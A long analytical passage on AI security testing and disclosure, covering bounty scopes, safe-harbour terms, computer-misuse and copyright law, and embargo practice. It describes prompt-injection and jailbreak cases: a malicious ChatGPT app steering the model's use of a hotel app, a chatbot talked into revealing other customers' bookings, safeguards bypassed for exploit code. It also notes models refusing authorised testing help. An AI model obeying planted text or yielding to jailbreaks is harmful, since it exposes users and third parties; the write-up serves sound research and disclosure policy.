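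| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Acting without authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (invented facts) | 1 | 6 |

The counts are small, but vendors generally accept reports of security flaws, such as ways to reach data or copy a model, much more readily than reports of safety flaws, which concern what a model says. Among the reasons given, eight vendors excluded flaws without a demonstrable impact, and seven regarded the behaviour as expected. Google argued that a jailbreak affects only the session of the user who performs it, and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible. The argument about sessions works for a pupil who gets a homework tutor to write an essay, but it is weaker for a hotel guest who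 gets a chatbot to write threats against the cleaning staff, because the person harmed is not the user.

Piao and colleagues sorted the vendors into three profiles. The 46 *proactive* vendors (17%) explained how to report AI flaws. Google, Microsoft and Anthropic were among the nine that gave detailed guidance, while eight others, including OpenAI, sent at least some AI reports to a separate channel without rewards. The 115 *silent* vendors (44%) had a way to report flaws but didn't mention AI in their policies. The other 103 (39%) were labeled *restrictive*, which is misleading because 96 of them had no reporting channel and only seven refused reports about AI. Silent vendors may still act on reports about AI. Cursor, which makes programming software, didn't mention AI flaws in its policy but fixed a prompt injection that let outsiders run code.

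The most useful result for a tester worried about lawsuits is that about a fifth of the 264 vendors offered some form of safe harbour. It appeared in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI and 18% of those that didn't. The share is probably lower still among companies like the one behind the travel chatbot, since the study left out businesses that merely install a chatbot on their website. The study also predates OpenAI's safety bounty, so it counts the company among the vendors without rewards. OpenAI now pays for some prompt injections and other AI-specific flaws.

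### HackerOne's safe harbour for AI research

A company that wants to promise testers protection can use a standard text for AI research that HackerOne released in January 2026, as Johnson reported in *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* (2026). HackerOne already had a similar text for security research, but its chief legal and policy officer, Ilona Cohen, said people were reluctant to test AI systems without clearer protection.

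A company that adopts HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* declares that good-faith AI research is authorised. To act in good faith, the tester must be looking for or correcting "a potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome", design the test to avoid any harm to individuals or the public, and use the results mainly to improve security or safety. HackerOne's definition for security research covers only security flaws and vulnerabilities, and applies only if the tester has no other purpose. The AI definition is wider on both counts, so it can cover a jailbreak that exposes no data. Testers may be found to have acted in bad faith if they withhold findings until the company pays, do unnecessary damage, take sensitive data, or copy a model to build a competing product.

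The company then makes three commitments. It exempts the research "on a limited basis" from any terms or usage policies that would interfere with it, so a ban on unsolicited safety testing would no longer apply. It promises not to sue or report testers, even if they bypass technical protections. If somebody else sues, the company will say that the research was in good faith, provided the tester asks and the company has the information, but it does not promise to pay for the tester's defence.

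The commitments apply only to research that the tester reports while the programme is active. Researchers don't usually report tests that find no flaw, so those tests may not be covered. A cautious team would send the company a short note even when it finds nothing.

They also apply only to AI systems that the company owns or controls. The travel company could adopt the statement for its chatbot, but it would not bind the firm that supplies the language model. If the university team tried to jailbreak the chatbot, the supplier might see forbidden prompts coming from the travel company's account and suspend it. The suspension would put the chatbot out of service for every customer, even though the team had the travel company's permission.

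The statement sets no limit on traffic, and it doesn't define "a limited basis" or mention account suspension. A tester could argue that an exemption from the terms leaves no breach to punish, but a company may have other grounds for suspension. OpenAI's terms, for example, allow it to suspend anyone whose use "could cause risk or harm", even if they haven't broken a rule. The statement is therefore a legal safe harbour but at most a weak technical one.

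The statement also doesn't settle who decides whether a tester acted in good faith. HackerOne's guide for companies recommends that neither side decide alone, that both look to common practice if they disagree, and that no company withdraw protection retroactively. This is better than the sole discretion that Meta and Anthropic claimed in 2024. But the guide names nobody to resolve a dispute, and its recommendations are not part of the statement.

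Testers have to check which companies have adopted the statement. HackerOne applies its security safe harbour to new programmes by default, but companies have to opt in to the AI version, and those that do get a badge on their programme page. The guide lists the UK Ministry of Defence and General Motors among the organisations that offer a safe harbour, but doesn't specify whether theirs covers AI research. OpenAI runs its bounties under its own rules on a rival platform, Bugcrowd. Johnson says OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control of their research programmes. Neither company responded to his request for comment.

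### The operators' case for restriction

An operator sees prompts and account details but can't reliably infer intentions from them. A doctoral student testing whether a chatbot will explain how to make a nerve agent may send the same messages as someone who wants to make one. If the operator stopped moderating the accounts of everyone who claimed to be a researcher, the person who wants to make the nerve agent would claim to be one too. A dangerous answer is also just as dangerous when a well-meaning researcher stores it carelessly.

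This argument is convincing against a blanket exemption from moderation but weak against a legal safe harbour. The operator must decide within seconds whether to block a prompt, but it can decide whether to sue months later, when it knows whether the person reported the flaw or sold it. Longpre and colleagues point out that an attacker who claimed legal protection would fail to meet its conditions when a court examined their conduct. An operator that promises not to sue good-faith testers therefore gives up little and gives attackers almost no help.

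Account suspension needs a different remedy, and Longpre and colleagues propose two. In the first, universities and other trusted organisations would verify researchers in advance. Each organisation would have its own API keys and answer for any misuse of them, so the operator would not need to judge every applicant. Meta has used a similar arrangement for research on its social media data, with the University of Michigan as intermediary. Longpre and colleagues concede that the operator could still pick only a few friendly organisations. Hobbyists would also need a nonprofit to vouch for them, and a university that had to answer for misuse might turn down its most controversial projects.

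The other option is to let researchers appeal after a suspension. The operator would publish its criteria, explain its decisions and preferably let outsiders review them. Hobbyists without an institution could use this process, and it would give attackers little, since they would have to justify their conduct to get their accounts back. But researchers lose time while they wait, and the platform may have changed before the study can resume. Verification in advance is therefore better for long studies on large platforms, with appeals as a fallback for everyone else.

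OpenAI's usage policies allow something close to advance approval. The company may exempt "specific partners" from some of its bans after considering who they are, what they propose to do and which safeguards they will use. This solves the problem of telling testers from attackers, but OpenAI alone decides who becomes a partner.

### Researcher access programmes

Access programmes raise the same concern on a larger scale. OpenAI selects the members of its red-teaming network from applicants, commissions their tests and decides which members to use. Some work as little as five to ten hours a year. Researchers can apply to a separate programme to study subjects such as safety and misuse. Such programmes can provide free credits or deeper access than the public gets, and there is an obvious case for vetting people before they run tests involving biological weapons.

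The company under test selects its testers, and in commissioned work it selects the questions too. It can end up with a friendly group even if it rejects no one for being critical, because staff may answer the people they know and critics may not apply. Longpre and colleagues report a strong impression among researchers that knowing OpenAI employees helped with access, and that applicants without connections sometimes heard nothing. This impression is weak evidence of favouritism, and they suggest that a backlog of applications may explain some of the missing replies. But the team that extracted part of OpenAI's models with permission was unusually well connected.

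Selection also affects what the public can conclude from the results. Suppose 100 teams apply to test a chatbot and the operator admits ten that mostly study bias. If those teams report few security flaws, that may be because nobody with the right skills was looking for them. Readers can't judge this unless the operator publishes how many teams applied, what they proposed and why it rejected the others.

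Longpre and colleagues recommend fixed selection criteria, a deadline for decisions and a reason for every refusal. These changes would cost little compared with the credits that operators already give away. A rejected team would know why and could revise its proposal or apply elsewhere instead of waiting months for a reply. Without an answer, a team that needs the live platform can only abandon the study or run it without permission and risk losing its account.

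## What does the law allow?

A team that tests a live platform without permission can lose its account and face legal action. Three kinds of law are relevant to most such tests. *Computer-misuse law* makes it a crime to access a computer, or a closed part of one, without permission. *Anti-circumvention law* forbids bypassing the digital locks on copyrighted works, including software. *Contract law* lets an operator sue a user who breaks the terms they agreed to.

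Breaking a contract isn't a crime, and a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. The university team accepted the travel company's terms when it opened accounts, but it has no contract with the firm that supplies the chatbot's language model. Computer-misuse law applies even without a contract, so the supplier could still complain about an intrusion into its servers.

The table gives the probable position in the United States when the operator hasn't agreed to the test.

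| What the tester does | Computer misuse | Anti-circumvention | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks a chatbot from their own account | Unlikely | Unlikely | Often a breach |
| Opens a new account after a suspension | Possible after a clear written ban | Unlikely | Usually a breach |
| Gets around a rate limit | Possible if the traffic disrupts the service | Unlikely | Often a breach |
| Reads another customer's records | Likely | Possible if the tester breaks a login system | Usually a breach |
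| Logs in with a password found online | Likely | Unlikely in most courts | A breach if the tester accepted the terms |
| Copies public pages without logging in | Unlikely | Unlikely | A breach only if the tester accepted the terms |

### Authorised access after *Van Buren*

The main American computer-misuse law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA). Its central offence is intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization", or exceeding authorised access, and so obtaining information (quoted by the law firm Gibson Dunn, 2021). For years, lawyers disagreed about whether someone who used a computer for a forbidden purpose had exceeded their access. If they had, anyone who broke a website's terms might be a criminal.

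The Supreme Court settled much of this on 3 June 2021 in *Van Buren v. United States*. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database that he was entitled to use only for police work. The Court ruled six to three that he had not violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) explains that a person "exceeds authorized access" under the Act by entering an area of the computer that is off limits to them, not by misusing an area they may enter.

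A pupil who jailbreaks a homework tutor is in much the same position as Van Buren, because she is allowed to use the chat window but uses it for a purpose the operator forbids. A customer who gets the travel chatbot to show a stranger's booking has a weaker defence, because the booking is in a part of the database that is closed to her.

The Court compared access to a gate that is either up or down. Akin Gump's *Landmark Supreme Court Decision on Federal Anti-Hacking Law* points out that the Court did not explain how a wrongdoer must get past the gate. The Court also left open whether contracts and policies count as barriers or only technical ones do.

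This gap is a problem for chatbots because operators sometimes use written instructions as barriers. Suppose the travel company's software lets the model retrieve every booking, and the only protection is a hidden instruction telling the model not to discuss other customers. A tester who persuades the model to ignore it hasn't bypassed a password or permission check. A court could decide that the gate was open, or that the instruction was itself a gate because it was part of how the company configured its system. The second reading seems better when strangers' records are at stake, since any customer would know those records weren't meant for her, but a tester can't be sure which reading a court would adopt.

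Two other parts of the Act matter to testers. The first punishes people who intentionally damage a computer by sending it code or commands, and damage includes making a service unavailable. *Van Buren* doesn't protect a tester who deliberately floods a chatbot. The second lets companies sue over violations, usually on the grounds that they lost at least $5,000 within a year. The cost of investigating an intrusion counts towards that sum, so a weekend's work by a few engineers could be enough.

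### The 2022 charging policy

The U.S. Department of Justice's *9-48.000*, a section of its manual for prosecutors last updated on 19 May 2022, narrows the criminal risk further. Federal prosecutors may not charge someone with exceeding authorised access unless the computer's owner has divided it into areas through code or configuration. They also may not charge someone solely for breaching a public website's terms. For example, they should not charge someone for creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental websites, which is close to what many AI testers do. But they may still charge a user who enters someone else's account when she is entitled only to her own.

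An operator can also withdraw permission. If it sends a clear written demand to stop, and the tester receives and understands it, the department treats any later access as unauthorised. A suspension notice that bans the person from the service, not just from one account, might have the same effect. A researcher who opens a new account after such a notice takes a greater legal risk than one who only ignored the terms of service.

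Under the policy, prosecutors should also decline a case if the evidence shows that the defendant intended and carried out good-faith security research. The policy's definition of security research, like HackerOne's, covers only work on security flaws by testers who have no other purpose.

This definition covers the travel team's search for leaked bookings, but not a test of whether a chatbot gives racist advice. HackerOne (2025) told the White House's science policy office that researchers who look for such non-security harms remain exposed to legal risk, and it has urged the department to extend the definition to cover them. But a researcher who asks a public chatbot for advice from her own account rarely needs the good-faith exception, because she doesn't enter a forbidden area. She would need it if the operator had banned her or if her test reached other people's data.

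Every federal prosecutor must follow the policy and consult the department's computer-crime specialists before bringing charges, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's 2022 press release, *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases*. But defendants cannot enforce the policy in court, and the department can change it without asking Congress. It does not bind state prosecutors, who have their own computer-crime laws, or prosecutors abroad. It also does not affect civil suits under the CFAA, so Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* warns researchers not to treat it as a firm assurance. An operator's promise not to sue partly protects researchers from such suits, since an operator that authorises a test can hardly claim that the access was unauthorised.

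Researchers had gained no firmer legal protection by August 2026. That month President Trump signed a memorandum that lets vetted private companies carry out cyber operations against foreign criminal groups. According to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a bulletin from Disclose.io, which campaigns for legal protection of researchers, the memorandum does not amend the CFAA or mention good-faith research.

### Accounts, rate limits and copyright

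Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 prohibits bypassing a technological measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. Every three years the Copyright Office considers exemptions, which the Librarian of Congress then adopts. In the round that ended in 2024, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption to let researchers study bias in generative AI models. HackerOne, the Hacking Policy Council and a group of academics supported him and asked for a wider exemption covering all research into the trustworthiness of AI.

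The Register of Copyrights recommended against the proposed exemption in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024). She considered the research valuable and thought it would probably count as fair use of any copyrighted software. But she found that researchers were held back by the fear of losing their accounts, which a copyright exemption would not prevent, rather than by section 1201. She also concluded that the methods they described probably didn't bypass any measure that the section protects.

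The Register of Copyrights accepted that a login system is a typical access control, and that breaking into one could violate section 1201. But the researchers proposed to open new accounts, sometimes after a ban, or to borrow a colleague's. Most district courts have held that someone who enters a valid password has not bypassed the login system, even without permission to use that password. The Register added that finding the conduct outside section 1201 did not mean she approved of it.

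Rate limits don't fit the statute's definition of an access control either. An access control requires users to supply something, such as a password, to get in, while a rate limit only requires them to slow down. The researchers mentioned waiting longer after each error message, which the Register regarded as obeying the limit and which OpenAI itself recommended. They also mentioned changing network addresses. The Register had little evidence on that technique, but cited a 2016 ruling that a block on traffic from certain internet providers did not effectively control access, because the defendants could still reach the service through other providers.

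The Register reasoned similarly about the safeguards that jailbreaks defeat. Filters, hidden instructions and safety training let an almost unlimited variety of prompts through, and users don't have to enter a code to get an answer. The system processes a jailbreak prompt like any other. She thought that adding a string of seemingly random characters to a request came closest to traditional circumvention, but doubted that even this bypassed the safety training any more than clever wording does.

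On 25 October 2024, the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* reported that the Librarian had adopted her recommendation in full. Another federal agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, had favoured an exemption modelled on the one for security research, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*. Some supporters were still pleased. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* calls the reasoning good news because the Office had in effect said that common testing methods do not violate section 1201.

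That reading is fair but warrants some caution. The Register herself called the record behind her findings thin, and a court with better evidence could disagree with her. Her conclusions also concern only one statute. Opening a new account after a ban may not be circumvention under that statute, but it is usually a breach of contract and may be unauthorised access under the CFAA.

The existing exemption for good-faith security research would not have helped much. It covers devices the researcher has lawfully acquired, but it covers other people's computer systems only if the owner or operator agrees. The AI researchers' supporters had copied that condition into their own proposed exemption. The Register noticed that the condition would make the new exemption pointless, since the supporters were complaining that operators did not agree.

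### The round that ends in 2027

The next round of exemption reviews is under way. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) reports that the Office received 43 petitions to renew existing exemptions, and that the Register intends to recommend all but one, which concerns the repair of medical devices. The Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* lists good-faith security research, so that exemption should continue from October 2027 to October 2030.

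The Office has sorted the requests for new or wider exemptions into ten classes. Supporters had until 7 December 2026 to submit their evidence, opponents have until 22 February 2027, and replies are due on 22 March. The Office's overview of the round does not list the classes, so readers need the notice of 28 October 2026 to see whether AI research is among them.

The Register invited AI researchers to try again if they could show that section 1201 was hindering them. But to win an exemption, they would have to argue that their methods are circumvention, which contradicts the finding that currently protects them. Unless an operator starts suing testers under section 1201, researchers may be better off without a new exemption.

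### Ten state AI bills

American states have begun to regulate the developers of the most capable models. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (Disclose.io, 2026) examines ten bills in seven states, four of which had become law by August 2026, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. They require large developers to assess catastrophic risks, publish safety plans and report incidents. None creates an offence for researchers or a safe harbour for authorised security research that uses an AI model.

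California's SB 53, signed on 29 September 2025, places its duties on developers. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage, for example through a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. It protects certain employees who report dangers at their own company, but gives outside testers no comparable protection.

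No ordinary security test comes near those thresholds, but Disclose.io worries that developers will react to the risk long before anything reaches that level. A developer that must show regulators how it prevents cyberattacks has one more reason to make its model refuse any request that looks like hacking. For example, a tester with the travel company's written permission might ask a commercial model to help interpret a scan of the company's website. The model has no access to the permission, and the developer has little to gain from building a way to check it.

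Disclose.io itself calls this an inference, and notes that AI companies already refused such requests before legislators drafted the bills. It would be hard to show that any particular refusal was due to a statute. The drafting still matters because it can determine whether an authorised test counts as a cyberattack. Michigan's bill refers to a cyberattack "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model" and does not specify that the attack must be unauthorised. Connecticut's law defines a cyberattack as access without authorisation, or beyond it, that impairs data or a system, so an authorised test falls outside the risk that a Connecticut developer must plan for. The developer may still refuse to help with the test.

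### Scraping public pages

The researchers who searched GitHub for suspect models and hidden prompts read only pages open to everyone. In April 2022, in *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn*, a federal appeals court for the western states held that collecting public profiles probably isn't access "without authorization", even though LinkedIn had demanded that hiQ stop. The court reasoned that a site anyone may read doesn't require authorization. The ruling doesn't extend to pages behind a login.

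hiQ still lost on contract. In November 2022 the trial court found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the following month it accepted a judgment of $500,000. In January 2024 another federal court in California ruled that Meta's terms did not forbid a company to scrape public pages while logged out. Researchers who want to catalogue the apps in a chatbot's store are therefore on safer ground if they can do so without an account.

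In the European Union, a 2019 directive allows research organisations to copy works for text and data mining if they have lawful access to them, and operators cannot remove this right by contract. This is an exception only to copyright law. The General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018, still covers names and other personal details, even when they are public. A European university could probably copy thousands of app descriptions without much difficulty, but it would need a legal basis and safeguards to store the conversations that ChatGPT users accidentally made searchable.

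### The EU code of practice

Companies voluntarily sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published on 10 July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. In its safety and security chapter, developers of the most capable models commit to giving an adequate number of independent external evaluators free access to those models after release, including the versions with the fewest safeguards. This commitment, which American law lacks, does not apply if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe.

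A signatory may not retaliate against these evaluators for their tests or publications, by legal or technical means. The promise therefore covers both lawsuits and account suspensions, the two things that Longpre and colleagues had asked developers to give up. It depends on several conditions:

- Evaluators must not intentionally disrupt the model's availability unless the company expressly permits it.
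- They must not intentionally access or use confidential user data in violation of EU law. If they come across such data, they may collect only what they need, must not spread it, and must delete it as soon as the law allows.
- They must not intentionally use their access for anything that seriously endangers public safety, or use their findings to threaten anyone.
- They must follow the company's published disclosure procedure, which normally may not hold back publication for more than 30 business days.

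Because of the word "intentionally", an evaluator loses the protection for setting out to overload a service, but not for sending queries that unexpectedly slow it down.

The main weakness is that the signatory publishes the selection criteria and chooses among the applicants. A hobbyist who never applied, or a critic the signatory rejected, can't be sure the promise covers them. The promise also doesn't bind prosecutors or businesses that build on a signatory's model, so the travel company could sue even if its supplier had signed.

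### National laws in Europe

A few countries protect researchers by statute, even if the operator never agreed to a test. Under a Belgian law of 26 April 2024, researchers are not liable for looking for a vulnerability if they mean no harm, do no more than is necessary and proportionate to confirm it, and alert the organisation and the national cybersecurity centre within 24 hours of finding it. They must also submit a full report within 72 hours, and they may not publish without the centre's agreement.

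Portugal added a similar exemption to its cybercrime law through a decree of 4 December 2025. The exemption excludes denial-of-service attacks, phishing and deliberate changes to data, and gives researchers ten days after a fix to delete what they obtained. *Policy Pulse* reports that Latvia's defence ministry proposed its own safe harbour for researchers and held a consultation on it until 28 August 2026. These protections suit security flaws better than safety flaws. A researcher who finds that a hotel's chatbot will write threats may struggle to show that this is legally a vulnerability.

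British law is stricter. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to seek access to a program or data knowing that the access is unauthorised. Prosecutors need not prove damage or a bad motive, and the Act has no general defence for good-faith research. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at a statutory defence for researchers who find and report vulnerabilities under certain safeguards. Until Parliament enacts one, a tester in Britain who lacks the operator's permission depends on prosecutors' discretion.

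### The travel chatbot

The two-account test carries little criminal risk in the United States, because the team asks only for its own bookings. Registering the second account under an invented name may break the company's terms, but federal prosecutors would not charge the team for that alone. The risk stays low if a stranger's itinerary appears unexpectedly, because the offence requires intent. But if the team then repeats the question to see whose itinerary comes up next, it can no longer claim that the access was unintentional.

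Displaying ten real customers' old itineraries differs because the team would be deliberately reading records closed to it. An American prosecutor might decline the case as good-faith research, though the team would have to explain why it didn't ask the company to check its own database. The company could still sue. In Belgium, the team would have to show that it needed ten itineraries to confirm the flaw, even though one would have been enough. In Britain, reading even one would probably be an offence.

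If the travel company gives the team written permission to read the itineraries, the access is authorised and isn't computer misuse in any of the three countries. But the company can't consent on behalf of the ten customers, and in Europe it would need a legal basis under data protection law for showing the team their itineraries.

Some harmful tests need no permission. A tester who sends the volunteer's bus bot one question every ten seconds, without intending to shut it down, may break no law but still leave passengers without timetables. The Minnesota researchers did not break into any computer when they sent bad patches to the Linux maintainers.

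Careful research can also breach a contract or break the law. If the travel company's terms forbid second accounts, the two-account test is a breach of contract, but it puts far less at risk than any test involving real customers, and the likely penalty is the closure of both accounts. A British tester who checks a leaking database with a single query, copies nothing and reports it within the hour may have committed a crime, even though she did everything an ethics board could reasonably ask except get permission.

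## When, to whom and in how much detail should a flaw be reported?

Legal protection for testers often depends on whether they report what they find. After reporting a flaw, they still have to decide how long to keep it secret, who else needs to know, and how much detail to publish.

### From private report to publication

Security researchers usually follow coordinated disclosure, which starts with a private report, continues through triage, an embargo and a fix, and ends with publication. Suppose the two-account test of the travel chatbot shows that one account can see the other's booking.

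The team first reports this privately to the travel company. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* lists what such a report should contain, including the flaw's type, severity and location, the steps to reproduce it, evidence such as screenshots, and any recommended repair. Reporters should also mention any plans to publish. If the team gives a publication date at the start, the company is less likely to mistake it for a threat later.

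During *triage*, the company's staff try to reproduce the flaw, check whether someone has already reported it, and decide how urgent it is. Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports to its security bounty within three business days. A small company may have nobody to do this work, so the report could sit in a customer-service inbox for weeks.

The *embargo* is the agreed period when the flaw stays secret while the company works on a fix. When the fix is ready, the team should retest with the same two accounts. Once the fix works, the team and the company can publish, ideally together.

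An embargo protects customers only if it ends, because without a deadline the company can keep postponing the repair while anyone else who finds the flaw can use it. Anthropic's security bounty sets no deadline. Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish, but tells them not to discuss a flaw with anyone else until it has given written permission. A researcher who never gets that permission has to stay silent or risk losing the policy's safe harbour.

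### Where the 90 days come from

Researchers often set the embargo at 90 days by convention. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has traditionally published flaws 45 days after the first report, whether or not a fix existed. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, chose 90 days when it started in 2014.

In January 2015, Google's Project Zero published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft was due to release the fix, even though Microsoft had asked it to wait. Google then added a grace period of up to 14 days for companies about to release a fix. In 2021 it began waiting 30 days after a timely fix before publishing technical details, to give users time to install the update. Many other researchers adopted the 90-day deadline, including Ahmed and colleagues in their study of extracted books.

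A 90-day deadline suits software that customers have to update on their own machines. The operator of a live platform can often repair it for everyone at once, as Moltbook did when it closed its database in less than three hours. Two weeks might be plenty for the travel company to add a missing permission check. But 90 days may be too short for retraining a model or redesigning a product.

Anthropic's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, which covers flaws the company finds in other people's software, allows more time if a fix is unusually hard to roll out or affects unusually many systems, and typically less if attackers are already using the flaw. Testers of AI platforms could sensibly start from 90 days and adjust for the same reasons.

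### How AI flaws differ

A missing permission check can usually be exploited on every attempt, but a jailbreak may work on only one attempt in ten. A platform employee who tries such a jailbreak five times has a 59% chance of seeing it fail every time, and may close the report as a mistake. Testers should therefore report how many attempts they made and how many succeeded, along with the date, the model and the settings. Checking the fix also takes repeated attempts, and the query-budget formula gives the number needed.

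A fix for a jailbreak may also be incomplete. Soon after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, researchers at Amazon got around its safeguards and had it identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases and that the answers it misses aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

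On his blog, Willison (2026) quotes an argument that no one could remove this capability without making the model worse at fixing bugs, because the prompts were requests for defensive work. An embargo that lasts until such a flaw is completely fixed may never end. The tester and the operator should instead agree to end it on a set date or when the operator meets a measurable target, such as blocking 99% of attempts.

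Jailbreaks also often work on several companies' models. If a tester warns only one company, the others stay exposed, and attackers who read about the first company's fix may try the same trick elsewhere. Warning several companies means that more people know about the flaw and that the slowest company can delay publication. Setting one publication date for all of them limits both problems. Businesses that build on a model also need a warning, but usually only the model's supplier knows who they are.

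The process can also stop at triage because the operator rules the report out of scope. Company policies often exclude jailbreaks, for example. The tester then has no promised fix to wait for, as happened to three researchers who tested apps inside ChatGPT.

### The ChatGPT Apps study

ChatGPT users can connect apps made by other companies, and the model reads the output of all of them in a single conversation. It can therefore use the apps together, for example by finding a flight with one and adding it to a calendar with another. *Confused ChatGPT* (Wang, Jha and Lin, 2026) found that a malicious app could plant text in the conversation that changed how the model later used a different app.

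Wang and colleagues built a malicious sightseeing app and a harmless hotel-booking app. They ran both only in their own accounts and never published them in the app store. In one demonstration, the user asked about Tokyo, but the model sent the hotel app a search for Osaka. In another, the model used the hotel app when the user hadn't asked it to. Both attacks worked on all six ChatGPT models tested, though one model needed different wording. The researchers ran several sessions per model but don't give success rates, so readers can't tell how reliable the attacks were.

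They also found undocumented settings that made the attack stronger and hid the planted text from the user. They analysed code that ChatGPT sends to anyone who connects an app, and found no third-party app that used these settings.

Wang and colleagues reported the flaw to OpenAI on 9 March 2026. OpenAI reviewed the report and ruled it out of scope because its programme at the time treated prompt injection as a matter of model behaviour rather than a platform vulnerability. The researchers argue that OpenAI had no category for platform design weaknesses that let one app interfere with another without stealing data. In May 2026, the undocumented settings were still available to every connected app.

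The researchers gave three reasons for publishing anyway. The basic attack used only documented features, so a determined attacker could find it independently. After the out-of-scope ruling, the researchers saw public disclosure as the available way to inform others. Finally, the app store had grown from 122 apps in December 2025 to 888 by May, and other companies building similar platforms could still avoid the same mistake.

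But publication could still do harm after the ruling, because an attacker can use the flaw however OpenAI classifies it. The ruling did weaken the usual reason for waiting, since OpenAI hadn't promised a fix. Users also couldn't protect themselves until someone told them about the problem, after which they could at least disconnect apps they didn't trust.

These arguments support publishing the design problem, because separating the apps properly would require a major redesign that would outlast any reasonable embargo. The arguments are much weaker for publishing the undocumented settings, which the researchers believed nobody had described before. The paper names the settings and includes sample code, so it may have saved attackers some work. But Wang and colleagues say OpenAI could have removed the settings immediately without affecting any documented feature.

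The researchers could have published the design problem and the hotel demonstration while withholding the names and code until a fixed date. They could also have asked CERT/CC to approach OpenAI, or resubmitted the report to OpenAI's safety bounty, which opened the same month and accepts some prompt injections. The paper mentions neither option.

### The August 2026 critique

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that reporting a jailbreak is difficult at nearly every large developer. They complain that many companies have no proper channel for reports, that existing bounties require indefinite secrecy, and that developers grade the reports themselves.

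Barton-Cooper and Gleave both have a stake in the subject. Barton-Cooper has found and reported jailbreaks, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for developers, including OpenAI. They want an independent clearinghouse that would use outside specialists, and this could bring work to organisations like FAR.AI. Much of their evidence comes from their own experience, so it is better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does.

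In October 2025, Barton-Cooper e-mailed xAI about a *universal jailbreak*, one that works across a wide range of harmful requests, and included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also tried the reporting tools inside Google's chatbot. The thumbs-down button produced no acknowledgement, and the form for legal complaints didn't guarantee action. Neither let them explain how a jailbreak worked.

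Researchers outside the bounty programmes do have places to report a jailbreak that helps with weapons of mass destruction, so the claim that they have nowhere safe to do so is overstated. Anthropic excludes jailbreaks from its security bounty but gives an e-mail address for them, and OpenAI has a separate form for model issues. In May 2025, Anthropic also began accepting reports of biological-weapons jailbreaks that people had found on social media (Anthropic, 2025). But an address alone doesn't ensure that anyone acts on a report, as Barton-Cooper's experience with xAI shows. Anthropic's policy doesn't include a specific deadline for answering e-mails about jailbreaks.

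The complaint about secrecy is better supported. Participants in Anthropic's biological jailbreak bounty may reveal that the programme exists and that they take part, but they may not disclose any jailbreak without permission, "even resolved ones", and this ban has no end date. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote similar terms from OpenAI's biological bounty, which cover all prompts, answers, findings and communications. A participant who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may therefore have no clear right to warn the other companies. But Anthropic's security bounty expressly allows researchers to report similar flaws to other organisations.

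Anthropic's terms also confirm that it grades reports itself. It pays up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak, using an internal rubric and its "sole criteria and discretion". Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that companies have a reason to understate severity, because a serious jailbreak is embarrassing. That is plausible, but they give no figures showing that companies grade too low, and a company that treated testers unfairly would eventually lose them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a public rubric and appeals to an independent expert, which would cost little and let outsiders check the grading.

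Google excludes jailbreaks from its reward scheme for a different reason. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote its view that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Bounties work best when each flaw has its own repair, and a company could pay for a hundred versions of one jailbreak without fixing the cause. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks. Anthropic's response to the Amazon report partly supports them, since Anthropic trained and tested a new classifier in under three weeks. Google's argument may be a good reason not to pay for every jailbreak, but it doesn't justify denying testers a channel where they can explain one to a person.

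### When secrecy is justified

Turning a description of a software flaw into an attack usually takes skill, but a jailbreak may work for anyone who can paste text. If a jailbreak produces instructions for a biological weapon, blocking the prompt the next day doesn't erase the copies of those instructions that people have saved. A blocked prompt can also still be dangerous, because an attacker might change a few words or try it on a downloaded model that its developer can no longer update. This is the best argument for keeping some jailbreaks secret after a fix.

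The argument applies to the prompts and the harmful answers, but is much weaker for the jailbreak's existence, its severity and the company's response time. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would also keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential, but would let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed period. Researchers could also inform governments and other affected developers. Even a general description can help an attacker decide what to try, so a specialist should read it before publication.

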